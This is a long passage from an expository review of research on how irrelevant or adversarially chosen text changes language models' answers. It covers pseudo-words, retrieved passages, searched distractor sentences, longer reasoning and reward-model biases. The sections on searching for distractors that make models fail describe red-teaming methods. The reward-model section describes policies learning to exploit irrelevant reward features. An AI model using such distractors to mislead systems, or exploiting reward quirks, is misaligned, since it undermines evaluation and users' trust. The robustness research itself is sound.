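The model's uncertainty before any text was added was somewhat related to how much its accuracy changed, but nearly unrelated to whether accuracy rose or fell. The researchers measured uncertainty as s(1 − s), where s is the accuracy with nothing added, so it is highest for questions the model gets right half the time. Its correlation with the squared change in accuracy was 0.66 when they computed both from the same answers, but that figure is inflated because the same lucky or unlucky answers affect both. With separate answers, the correlation fell to 0.21, though noise would limit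 even a perfect relationship to about 0.43.

This fits the medical results of Hong and colleagues, whose distractors changed more answers when the model only weakly preferred the right option. But unlike pseudo-words, their distractors pushed the model toward a particular wrong option.

### Flips without a shortcut

A spurious correlation in the training data seems unlikely to have linked "grfogdm" to "19" rather than "20". Language models also tend to repeat words from earlier in the prompt, whatever their meaning, but pseudo-words contain little that a model could repeat.

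Ordinary web pages, random real tokens and earlier questions with their answers also made GPT-5.4 unstable, which makes it less likely that the models had just learned a peculiar way of responding to garbled messages. On MMLU-Pro, the earlier questions caused the most instability, perhaps because they most resembled the task.

So these flips violate counterfactual invariance, but they aren't evidence that the models learned an association with the text's content. The simplest explanation is that adding any text affects a model's answers. This effect shifts answers in different directions on different questions, in a pattern that depends on the model, rather than lowering accuracy uniformly.

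This makes individual examples weak evidence. If a model answers a question correctly, then gets it wrong after someone adds a remark about a parrot, the mention of a parrot may not have caused the error. Large drops in average accuracy are harder to explain this way. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 32 points when Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant clauses to mathematics problems, while pseudo-words never lowered any of these eight models' accuracy on a benchmark by more than 5.9 points. Instability also can't explain why nearly all the newly wrong answers in Jia and Liang's tests were taken from the added sentence.

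Testers also need to choose their neutral text carefully. Ten tokens of pseudo-words made GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 unstable, but the changes in GPT-5.4 had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens. A short control therefore shows little about which questions a long distractor would affect. Even when texts were of broadly similar length, the changes caused by different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro, though noise lowers that figure.

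### Retrieved passages and agreement between models

The lack of agreement between models suggests a possible way to tell shortcuts from instability. A distractor that triggers a shortcut many models learned should affect them in similar ways, whereas instability should affect each model differently.

Passages from search results do affect models in similar ways. Many chatbots search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt, including passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, told models to answer from a given passage and to output "NO-RESPONSE" if it didn't contain the answer. They defined the distracting effect of passage p on question q as

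DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p),

which is the probability that the model answers anyway. Across seven open models, the correlations between the models' scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.76. The researchers concluded that how distracting a passage is depends mostly on the passage itself.

Higher scores also predict more errors when the right answer is available. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, adding a passage that lacked it and scored above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model. Adding one that scored below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5 points. The low-scoring passages are a rough control for the effect of added text, so much of the drop with high-scoring passages came from their content.

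In one example, the question is which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage describes the song's connection to *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. The small model Falcon-3-3B chose *Smokey and the Bandit II* even though it also had the correct passage. That looks more like a shortcut than a reasonable reading, since the distracting passage explicitly rejects that answer. The passage's distraction score was 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and 0.04 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, so models can differ a lot in how easily they are distracted, even when broadly the same passages are more distracting for all of them.

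These correlations aren't directly comparable with the 0.00 for pseudo-words, because Amiraz and colleagues measured whether a model answered when it should have abstained, while Zhang and colleagues measured changes in accuracy. The retrieval study also compared passages of different kinds, some of which contained a tempting wrong answer, whereas the pseudo-word study used the same ten passages for every question. Some models may also have ignored the instruction and answered from memory. Amiraz and colleagues point out that this would affect all passages for one question similarly, so it shouldn't distort comparisons within a question. But if models tend to know the same facts, it could raise a correlation calculated across questions.

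Agreement between models can have other causes too. In *Breaking Focus*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for distractors that would make a model fail on a given question. For about 82% of questions, the search either succeeded against both models in a pair or failed against both. Given the share of vulnerable questions in their results, chance agreement would be about 54%. But some questions, such as which mountain is the highest, are so easy that hardly any distractor works, and models would agree on those without sharing a shortcut.

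If models agree well beyond what the difficulty of the questions explains, model-specific instability is unlikely to be the main cause. The cause could still be a shared shortcut, a reasonable reading that several models arrive at, or a flawed distractor that changes the correct answer. Disagreement doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because one model may have learned a shortcut that another did not. Jia and Liang used a search to tailor gibberish to particular networks, and it did far less damage to others.

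A better test would give the same models the same questions, once with pseudo-words and once with meaningful distractors, and record which wrong answer each model chose. If the models converged on the answer the meaningful distractor suggested, but not with pseudo-words, the distractor's content would be responsible. The test would still need something else, such as a distractor that explicitly rejects the wrong answer, to distinguish a shortcut from a reasonable reading.

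### Distractors found by search

The pseudo-words were random, but many well-known distractors were found by searching for text that causes errors. Suppose a random sentence has a 10% chance of changing a model's answer to any given question. Someone who can try 20 sentences on each question will find one that works for 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of the questions if the attempts are independent. The real figure would be lower because different sentences partly affect the same questions. The 10% rate is an estimate of how often stray text changes an answer, and the higher rate applies to an attacker who gets 20 attempts.

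The best-known search produced a fact about cats. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, wanted sentences that would make reasoning models fail at mathematics whatever the problem was. Their search had several stages:

1. They started with 2,000 problems and dropped the 382 that DeepSeek V3 got wrong, which left 1,618.
2. GPT-4o added text to each problem and revised it up to 20 times, until V3 gave a wrong answer. This worked on 574 problems, or 35%.
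3. They gave those 574 altered problems to the stronger model DeepSeek R1, which got 114 wrong.
4. They checked the 114 by hand. Only 60% still had the same meaning as the original problem, and R1's answer was really wrong in about 80% of those.
5. From the remaining cases they chose three sentences that could follow any problem.

The 35% in the second stage could come from repeated attempts alone, since a 2% chance of a wrong answer from V3 on each of 20 attempts would produce about the same figure. The fourth stage shows another problem with searching. An attacker rewarded for wrong answers will also find text that changes the problem, because that makes the old answer wrong too.

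Rajeev and colleagues then did the right thing and tested the three sentences on a new sample of 225 problems. The table shows how many times more often each model failed than it did without them:

| Added sentence | DeepSeek R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 | 1.24 |
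| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Failure with any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

If the results list the sentences in the same order as the examples, the cat fact didn't increase R1's errors and increased the smaller model's by about a quarter. Neither result supports the paper's headline claim that the cat fact more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

The threefold increase in the last row has a different problem, which is that it compares one attempt with three. R1 failed on 1.5% of attempts without an added sentence, and on 4.5% of problems with at least one of the three sentences. Even if the sentences had no effect, a 1.5% error rate would produce at least one error in three attempts 4.4% of the time (1 − 0.985³), assuming the errors were independent. The same calculation gives 8.2% for the smaller model, and the observed figure was 8.0%. Errors usually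 cluster on hard problems, so the fair baseline is probably somewhat lower. But Rajeev and colleagues describe no adjustment for the extra attempts, so the combined figures are poor evidence that the sentences have any effect.

These figures come from the March 2025 version, and newer figures may differ. According to Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, the researchers later presented the work at the 2025 Conference on Language Models.

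The sentence about 175 had the largest effect on R1, and unlike the cat fact, it suggests an answer. In one geometry problem, R1 found the correct length, 61, without the added sentence. With the sentence, it reached contradictions, wrote that the problem "suggests the answer could be around 175", and answered 175. It treated the sentence as a hint from the problem's author, which is an understandable reading.

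Huang and colleagues ran a more intensive search on multiple-choice questions. One language model wrote a distracting sentence aimed at each wrong option, and the target model answered the altered question several times. The search kept a distractor if every answer was wrong. Otherwise it extended the most promising ones, while checking that the question kept its meaning and didn't grow too long. The table gives the average accuracy of seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now outdated:

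| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original question | 84.3% |
| Longer wording with the same meaning | 75.7% |
| Distractor written without a search | 77.4% |
| Distractor found by search | 32.3% |

Distractors chosen without a search hurt performance no more than longer wording did. The 52-point loss therefore measures how these models handle text that someone selected because it made a model fail, not how they handle ordinary irrelevant text.

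Requiring every answer to be wrong may not protect much against noise, because the search may have used the same near-zero temperature at which Huang and colleagues evaluated the models. At that temperature, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating the question adds little protection. The requirement also wouldn't rule out the kind of instability that Zhang and colleagues found, in which added text changes an answer consistently but for no reason connected to the text's content.

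A training experiment suggests that instability isn't the whole explanation. Huang and colleagues trained three small models to prefer right answers over wrong ones, using part of a set of about 1,200 examples from their tests. On the remaining distracted questions, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 68.0%, and the other two models improved by 18 and 23 points. Such large gains on new questions would be surprising if the failures were unrelated, so the distractors probably had something in common that the models learned to resist. The models may have learned only to avoid whichever option the extra text favored, since each distractor was written to promote a wrong one. BiDAF learned a similarly narrow defense when Jia and Liang retrained it.

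If a distractor was chosen by searching for the most damaging sentence, measuring how much its content matters requires a control chosen by a similar search. For each question, a tester could try equal numbers of meaningful sentences and pseudo-word passages, keep the most damaging of each, and compare the two on newly generated answers. Comparing the most damaging of 20 meaningful sentences with a single random passage would give the meaningful sentences 19 extra chances to harm the model's answer.

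## Distractors when a model reasons for longer

The models in the pseudo-word study ran with little or no reasoning. Before answering, a reasoning model normally writes out its working, called a *reasoning trace*, and users can ask for a longer one. A longer trace gives the model more chances both to notice that a detail is irrelevant and to find a use for it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning made several models less accurate.

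### Counting to two

In the simplest task, the prompt names two things, such as an apple and an orange, and ends by asking how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. One to five distractors appear between the named things and the question. In half of the 5,000 questions, the distractors are statements full of numbers and probabilities, and in the other half, they are snippets of Python code.

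The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways:

- They requested it. Claude and the open models got a budget of tokens and an order to use all of it, while OpenAI's models got a setting of low, medium or high.
- They left the length to the model, collected five answers to each question, and ranked the five by length. They then compared the accuracy of the shortest answers with that of the second shortest, and so on.

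Here is what happened with the numerical distractors:

| | Longer reasoning on request | Longer reasoning by the model's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Fell by a similar amount |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rose, then leveled off | Fell |
| o3 | Stayed near 100% | Fell slightly, staying above 92% |

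Each accuracy comes from hundreds of questions, so sampling noise can't explain the larger drops. OpenAI's o3 was the most stable of these models, perhaps partly because it wrote shorter traces. But it wasn't resistant to every kind of distractor. With Python snippets, o3 improved when it reasoned more but was still less accurate than Claude Opus 4, whose accuracy fell to about 80%.

### Long answers as a cause or a symptom

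The second method, which ranks answers to the same question by length, keeps hard questions from dominating the long answers, but it doesn't show that length caused the errors. A model may write more because it is already confused.

Results on logic puzzles suggest that this happens. Gema and colleagues gave nine models puzzles in which the solver works out who sits where from dozens of clues. When the models chose how long to reason, longer answers were less accurate for all nine. When the researchers requested more reasoning, four models improved, and the researchers reported no clear trend for the other five. If length itself had caused the errors, requesting more reasoning should also have lowered accuracy.

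DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the counting task fell from 70% to 30% only with the second method, so the drop is weak evidence that longer reasoning misleads the model. The evidence for Claude Opus 4 is stronger because its accuracy fell with both methods. Requesting more reasoning is also an imperfect test, because telling a model to spend thousands of tokens counting two fruits suggests that the question is harder than it looks. But the Claude models also got worse with a milder prompt that told them they didn't have to use the whole budget.

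### How two games became 26

In one prompt, you have a board game and a video game. The prompt also includes a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability about who gave you each one. A friend says that you probably have no more than 38 games and that the number is probably divisible by 2. The question is how many games you have.

With its reasoning budget set to zero, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. Its answer still included a short explanation, so a budget of zero doesn't eliminate all reasoning. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it arrived at 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages. It calculated that 13 × 2 = 26, which is even and below 38, and answered 26.

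In the trace, the model tried to infer what the question's author wanted. It wrote that such precise numbers might hint at something more complex, and that the word "calculate" suggested using them. Someone who assumes that every detail in a question has a purpose might reason similarly. But it is a poor reading, because a chance of being imported doesn't affect how many games there are.

Gema and colleagues also tried remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases, and how language models behave, including a claim that 90% of models agree on a wrong total, 4. These distractors had almost no effect; the largest drop was about 2 percentage points. They are a rough control for added text, so the numbers and code probably lowered performance through their content.

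Another experiment, using questions that imitate famous puzzles, suggests that models rely on a learned shortcut. One question describes a room of people in which the chance of a shared birthday is 50.7%, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Responses often began by comparing the question to the birthday paradox, then applied the mathematics that the real paradox needs. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy when the researchers set the reasoning budget, most of all for o3. The researchers think the extra text made the famous puzzle harder to recognize. If so, the models had been relying on the familiar wording, and the distractors helped by disrupting that shortcut.

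### Which details predict a student's grade

The counting task reveals a model's errors, and the trace suggests how they happened. Another task lets researchers compare how much weight a model gives to each of several features. Gema and colleagues took records of 500 students from a public dataset and asked models to predict each student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Each record lists daily hours of study, sleep, socializing, physical activity and extracurricular activities, along with stress level and gender.

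Study time is the best predictor of the real grades, with a correlation of 0.73. The researchers also measured how strongly each feature correlated with the grades a model predicted. With no reasoning budget, Claude Opus 4's predictions correlated fairly strongly with study time. As the budget grew, they correlated less with study time and more with sleep, stress and physical activity, which are much weaker predictors of the real grades. The predictions also became less accurate.

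One student studied 6.2 hours a day, slept 6.4 hours, and spent 9 hours on physical activity. His actual grade was 7.3. Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 with no reasoning budget, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and 5 with 16,384. In both reasoning traces, the model went through the record field by field, called the study time substantial, and then raised concerns about exhaustion from too much exercise and too little sleep. In the longer trace, those concerns outweighed the other factors.

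This seems reasonable, because a model with no other data can't know that sleep hardly matters in this sample, and a teacher might also worry about a student who exercises for nine hours a day. The sleep and activity figures are therefore weak evidence to which the model gave too much weight, rather than distractors in the strict sense.

The correlations also don't show that the model relies on a particular feature. Showing that would require changing the feature while keeping the others fixed, which may be impossible for study time. In the four student records that the researchers quote, the five kinds of hours add up to exactly 24, so an hour less of study means an hour more of something else. A prediction based only on study time would then show some correlation with the other activities too. A cleaner test would move two hours from sleep to socializing, keep study time fixed, and check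 whether the prediction changed. Stress level and gender would be easy to change on their own.

The experiment shows that the reasoning budget made a difference. The students were the same at every budget, so the data can't explain the shift in correlations. Larger budgets clearly hurt Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but Qwen3-32B improved. When the models chose how long to reason, most showed no clear trend.

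### What worked examples correct

Putting 8 or 16 other students and their real grades into the prompt made every model more accurate. Claude Opus 4's predictions then followed study time closely at all budgets, and the harm from longer reasoning disappeared for nearly every model. (It persisted in o3-mini.)

The models may not have learned from the examples that study time matters most. In the sample traces, Claude Opus 4 looked for the most similar student and adjusted that student's grade slightly. For a woman who studied 9.5 hours, slept 5.4 and was highly stressed, it found another with 9.4 hours of study, 5.2 of sleep and high stress, whose grade was 8.98. It predicted 8.9, and the first woman's actual grade was also 8.98. Copying from a near match works even if the model hasn't identified which of the shared features affects the grade.

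A modified dataset shows the limits of this method. Gema and colleagues grouped the students so that those who studied more tended to have higher grades overall (a correlation of 0.63) but lower grades within each group (about −0.96). The root-mean-square error, roughly the typical error in grade points, was 0.2 to 0.25 with examples from the test student's own group, 0.5 to 0.65 with examples from a mixture of groups, and 1.2 to 1.5 with examples from a different group. Longer reasoning made no noticeable difference in any of these conditions, so it didn't compensate for unsuitable examples.

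### Eleven datasets and two kinds of average

The counting questions are artificial. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, NoisyBench, to test how reasoning models handle irrelevant text more like that found in real use. It draws on three datasets that require finding facts in documents, three of difficult reasoning problems, three multiple-choice tests of social bias and of models' attitudes toward themselves, and two in which the model handles customer service for a shop or an airline. They asked each question on its own, with random documents, with random chats, and with distractors that resemble the question.

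They summarized the eleven scores with a harmonic mean,

n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ),

which gives very low scores a lot of weight. The harmonic mean of 90 and 10 is 18, whereas their ordinary average is 50. The table gives both for two models, with the ordinary averages calculated from the published scores:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro, harmonic | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, harmonic | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ordinary |
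|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 77.8 | 80.2 | 32.4 | 48.5 |
| Random documents | 70.8 | 74.2 | 11.6 | 36.2 |
| Random chats | 62.5 | 67.3 | 23.0 | 37.2 |
| Question-like distractors | 48.0 | 57.0 | 6.3 | 26.8 |

With question-like distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell 38% by the harmonic mean and 29% by the arithmetic mean. The gap is much larger for the small Llama model, whose score fell 81% by the harmonic mean, the source of the paper's headline figure, but 45% by the arithmetic mean. Much of that gap comes from the shop dataset, where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. If that score had not changed, the harmonic mean would have been 18.6 instead of 6.3.

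The small model's average score fell 25% with random documents and 45% with question-like distractors, so resemblance to the question probably mattered a good deal. By the harmonic mean, though, almost any text seemed enough to distract the model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's losses were also uneven, with five of the eleven datasets accounting for about 86% of them. On one dataset of questions that combine facts from several documents, its score fell from 84.0 to 33.0, but on competition mathematics it fell only from 87.7 to 83.2.

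### Whether the added passages were irrelevant

The document-based datasets already included misleading passages. For the others, Lee and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the question-like distractors so that they made the problem harder without changing its answer. They then had a language model check the results, which removed 2.7% of the data.

That figure isn't very reassuring, because the checking prompts describe a distractor as an incorrect answer option. One is used to check whether the distractor is the same type as the right answer, such as a date for a date, which makes little sense for a document of several thousand words. The other is mainly used to check that the distractor doesn't give the answer away. The researchers don't describe any human check, and when a stricter model audited the irrelevant clauses in school mathematics problems, it rejected most of them.

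The bias test is especially vulnerable. In the examples that the researchers print, the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, and almost any new information about the people involved could undermine that answer. In one example, Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar refused to sign a permission slip, and the question is which of them strictly obeys their husband. The distractor adds stories about both families. According to the model's reasoning, Noor listens to her husband and accepts his view in one of them. The model chose Noor, but the listed answer is that there is not enough information. One act of agreement is weak evidence that she strictly obeys him, and a stereotype may have influenced the model, but the added text is directly relevant to the question.

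DeepSeek R1's score on this test fell from 93.0 to 33.7. Under the researchers' stated rule, a model gets credit if any of eight attempts is right, so R1 must have failed all eight on about two thirds of the questions. Sampling noise doesn't explain such consistent failure. A strong bias could explain it, as could passages that changed the correct answer, but the score doesn't show which was responsible.

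Lee and colleagues cite this drop, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 94.0 to 60.5, as evidence that even random text can make a model misbehave. But in their results table, both drops occur with the question-like distractors. With random documents, the two models scored 87.0 and 90.0.

In NoisyBench, models wrote more and were less accurate the more closely a distractor resembled the question. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer outputs. When the researchers ranked five answers by length, as in the counting task, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset they tried with question-like distractors. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two of those datasets. Again, the results don't show whether the length caused the errors or was a symptom of confusion.

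### What attention can prove

A language model computes *attention* weights, which determine how much information each step takes from each earlier token. They look like a direct record of what the model used. Lee and colleagues gave the counting questions to a small Qwen model and found much more strong attention to the distractors when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly.

That is consistent with reliance on the distractors, but we would expect it anyway, because a model that is multiplying 13 by 2 has to look up the 13. The attention could therefore result from a mistake the model had already made for some other reason. A model may also attend to a sentence in order to dismiss it, as the researchers acknowledge. The attention weights show where information came from, but not whether it affected the answer.

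An intervention is more informative. In their medical study, Hong and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the distractor and counted how many answers changed. The same experiment on the counting questions would show whether the wrong answers depend on attention to the distractor.

### A reward for finding the useful passage

Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. Telling models how to search a cluttered prompt had mixed effects, and training them to imitate good answers usually made them worse. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing well, worked better.

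The usual reward depends only on the final answer. A model can earn it by remembering the fact, by guessing, or by finding the right passage, and it learns the same lesson each time. The researchers therefore added a second reward, which works as follows:

1. The training problem comes with a distractor, a useful hint, both, or neither. The hint contains background information and leaves out the answer.
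2. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases whatever it considers useful into a marked section.
3. Another language model compares that section with the real hint and gives a reward of one or zero.

The table gives harmonic means on NoisyBench with question-like distractors:

| | Before training | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
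| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The second reward added about 2 points for each model. Most of the improvement in the two smaller models came from the ordinary reward. The paper reports a much larger benefit for Qwen3-4B with random documents, from 38.1 to 55.5, but the eleven scores in that row have a harmonic mean of 44.6.

The share of traces in which distractors misled the model also fell during training, which suggests that the method works as intended. But the same procedure produced the question-like distractors in training and many of those in the test, so the models may have learned to recognize that style of writing, much as BiDAF learned to skip the last sentence of a paragraph.

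### Distractors that appear in the written reasoning

Another way to study the effect of reasoning is to compare a reasoning model with the model it was developed from. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) did this for questions about images in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* To build their benchmark, Distract-Bench, they edited 506 pictures to add something true, clearly visible and irrelevant, and people checked every edit.

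| | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with distractor | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 80.0% | 73.7% | 6.3 |
| Five reasoning versions of it | 71.9–83.4% | 61.3–75.3% | 8.1–12.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 84.8% | 83.6% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 85.0% | 81.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 78.1% | 3.6 |

All six reasoning versions lost more accuracy on the edited pictures than the models they came from. Blur, noise and similar damage affected the two kinds of model about equally, so the reasoning versions don't seem to be more fragile in general. But five of the six comparisons use the same base model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be. If that model happened to do well on the edited pictures, all five differences would be too large. The gap between the two Qwen3 models is about 14 pictures.

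Sun and colleagues then counted how often the models' written answers mentioned the distractor. GPT-5 mentioned it in 9.1% of its right answers and 53.4% of its wrong ones. For Qwen3-VL Thinking, the figures were 32.2% and 67.7%. The researchers conclude that distractors often enter the reasoning and lead to the wrong answer.

Many of these mentions seem to have been harmless. In the same study, wrong answers that mention the distractor make up 11.3% of all GPT-5's answers, but its accuracy fell by only 3.6 points. Unless the distractors also turned many wrong answers into right ones, GPT-5 would have missed most of those questions even without the distractors. A model that has trouble with a picture may describe more of what is in it.

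Written reasoning is better evidence when it contains a specific step that leads to the answer. Claude Opus 4's answer of 26 is hard to explain unless the model used the 13, and the trace describes how it did so. A tester could still check this by replacing 13% with 17% in the prompt. If the model relies on that percentage, its answer should change to 34, which is also even and below 38. The opposite error is also possible. In the medical study, a model dismissed the remark about a parrot in its reasoning and then used it.

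### A hundred irrelevant rules

Even a lot of irrelevant text doesn't always disrupt a chain of reasoning. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave sixteen open models a starting fact and four rules to apply in sequence (if A then B, if B then C, and so on), then asked whether the last item in the chain was true. They replaced the letters with random labels and mixed in up to 128 rules about unrelated labels.

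Most models stayed at or near perfect accuracy with 32 irrelevant rules. Llama 3.1 8B was the first to slip, at 90%. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% with 64 rules, and three other models fell to 80% with 128. Nine of the sixteen models never dropped below 95%. Reasoning models had no clear advantage or disadvantage, since four of the nine reasoning models and three of the seven ordinary ones dropped below 95%. The test used only 20 problems per condition, too few to detect a small decline.

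These distractors are easy to ignore in one respect, because their rules share no labels with the real chain. A model that follows the links from the starting fact never encounters them. They also contain nothing like the 13%, which a model could mistakenly use in a calculation.

The test may also overstate some models' robustness, because the correct answer is always "True" and a model that answered "True" to everything would get a perfect score. In another part of the study, Islam and colleagues added a statement that contradicted the middle of the chain and counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. Six of the seven ordinary models scored zero and the seventh scored 0.3%, and they usually answered "True". The prompt never told them what to answer if the premises conflicted, so this isn't clear proof of overstability. But their high scores with irrelevant rules could come partly from a preference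 for "True". Testing them on broken chains, where the last item doesn't follow, would show how much this preference raises their scores.

### Why reasoning can help with one distractor and hurt with another

In the pseudo-word study, more reasoning made the models' answers somewhat more stable. This study and the counting study tested models in very different situations, which may be why their results seem to conflict.

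Made-up words give a model nothing to reason about. Some of the errors they cause are arithmetic slips and hasty choices, which a model can catch by working through the problem. The percentages in the counting questions can be used in further calculations, so a model that keeps working has more opportunities to use them. Claude Opus 4 also got nearly all the counting questions right without a reasoning budget, so extra reasoning could lower its accuracy far more than raise it. The exam questions in the pseudo-word study left much more room for improvement.

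Longer reasoning doesn't always do harm when a distractor contains a usable number. Gema and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 the most distracting problems from GSM-IC, the collection with the neighbor's bus ride, and larger reasoning budgets did no harm. The researchers point out that those distractors are simple statements, while the ones in the counting task look like difficult mathematics. The models also wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning on the GSM-IC problems, less than on the counting questions. Perhaps models reason at length about a distractor only when it looks like a puzzle.

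None of these four studies includes a frontier model from late 2026, and newer models may no longer make the counting errors. An experiment could test this account by giving one such model the same questions with pseudo-words, plain irrelevant numbers and puzzle-like numbers, each at several reasoning budgets. It would need questions that the model gets right about 70% of the time with nothing added, so that accuracy could rise or fall with more reasoning.

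## Reward models that respond to length, tone and style

A distractor that misleads a question-answering model makes one answer wrong, but a reward model's error can spread to another model. Developers train that second model to earn high scores from the reward model, so if the reward model gives extra points for an irrelevant feature, the second model may add the feature to everything it writes.

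According to *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), text generators that predate chatbots were rewarded for using the same words as a reference text, and some learned to produce disfluent text that scored well. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reward models now learn from human preferences, but they can still learn to reward features that accompany good answers without making them better.

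### How a reward model learns from pairs

Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response somebody preferred. The reward model gives each response a score r. The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the scores are equal, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A language model processes the prompt and response, and a *reward head* turns its final activations into a score. The head is usually a single linear layer, which multiplies each activation by a weight and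 adds up the results.

This procedure doesn't distinguish the reasons for a preference from features that happen to accompany it. Suppose the longer response won 70% of the comparisons and the model could detect only which response was longer. It would do best by giving the longer response ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, extra points. A real model can detect much more, but length is easy to detect, and models can rely on easy features at the expense of harder ones, as they did with the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

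Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that a method can in principle isolate the relevant factors if the people giving feedback differ enough in their irrelevant preferences. But if they all favor long answers, the data look the same as if length were part of quality, so collecting more data of the same kind may not help.

### Longer answers

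In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for several such biases. One was an older model built on the language model DeBERTa, and the other four were recent models with up to 8 billion parameters. Among the recent models was Skywork-Llama-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench2, a general benchmark.

For the length test, a small Llama model solved each GSM8K problem 100 times. The researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words. The Llama model then rewrote the correct solution in a wordier way, bringing the average to 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one:

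| | Correct solution as written | Wordier correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for longer answers. The newer models prefer shorter ones. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

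These models compute a score rather than sampling text, so sampling noise isn't a concern. However, the researchers describe checking the original solutions but not the wordier versions, so some of the penalty could be for mistakes that the rewriting introduced. They also didn't lengthen the incorrect solutions, which would have shown whether the newer models can still tell a correct solution from an incorrect one when both are wordy.

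On ordinary responses from RewardBench2, all four newer models gave higher scores to longer responses on average, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. This doesn't contradict the test. If better responses tend to be longer, even a model that responds only to quality will give longer ones higher scores, so the correlation can be positive even when length itself lowers the score.

### Hedged answers

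To test tone, Fein and colleagues compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a good reward model should rank the four possible answers in this order:

1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
3. incorrect and hedged
4. incorrect and direct

So hedging should slightly lower a correct answer's score and raise an incorrect one's. The researchers used four sets of questions, including GSM8K in multiple-choice form and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. When they hedged the correct answer and left the incorrect one direct, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

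Hedging didn't help incorrect answers either. In 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the direct version of an incorrect answer usually scored higher than the hedged version. On the GSM8K questions, Skywork-Llama-8B gave the hedged version a higher score only 0.7% of the time.

Skywork-Llama-8B's preference for direct answers over hedged ones barely depended on whether it could identify the correct answer, which makes the preference harder to defend. On MMLU questions where it ranked the direct answers correctly, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged version 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.6% on questions where it ranked them incorrectly.

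The test has no matched control. A neutral opening of the same length, such as "I have now read the question, and I think the answer is X", might also lower the score. Without that comparison, the 22.6 points could include a general effect of putting any words before the answer.

### Answer order, agreement and familiar style

The cleanest test changes only the order of the options. The prompt lists four possible answers in a sentence, and the response is the correct answer. The researchers put that answer first in the list in one version and last in the other. Both versions contain the same words, so a general effect of adding text can't explain any difference in results, and the order has no bearing on which answer is correct.

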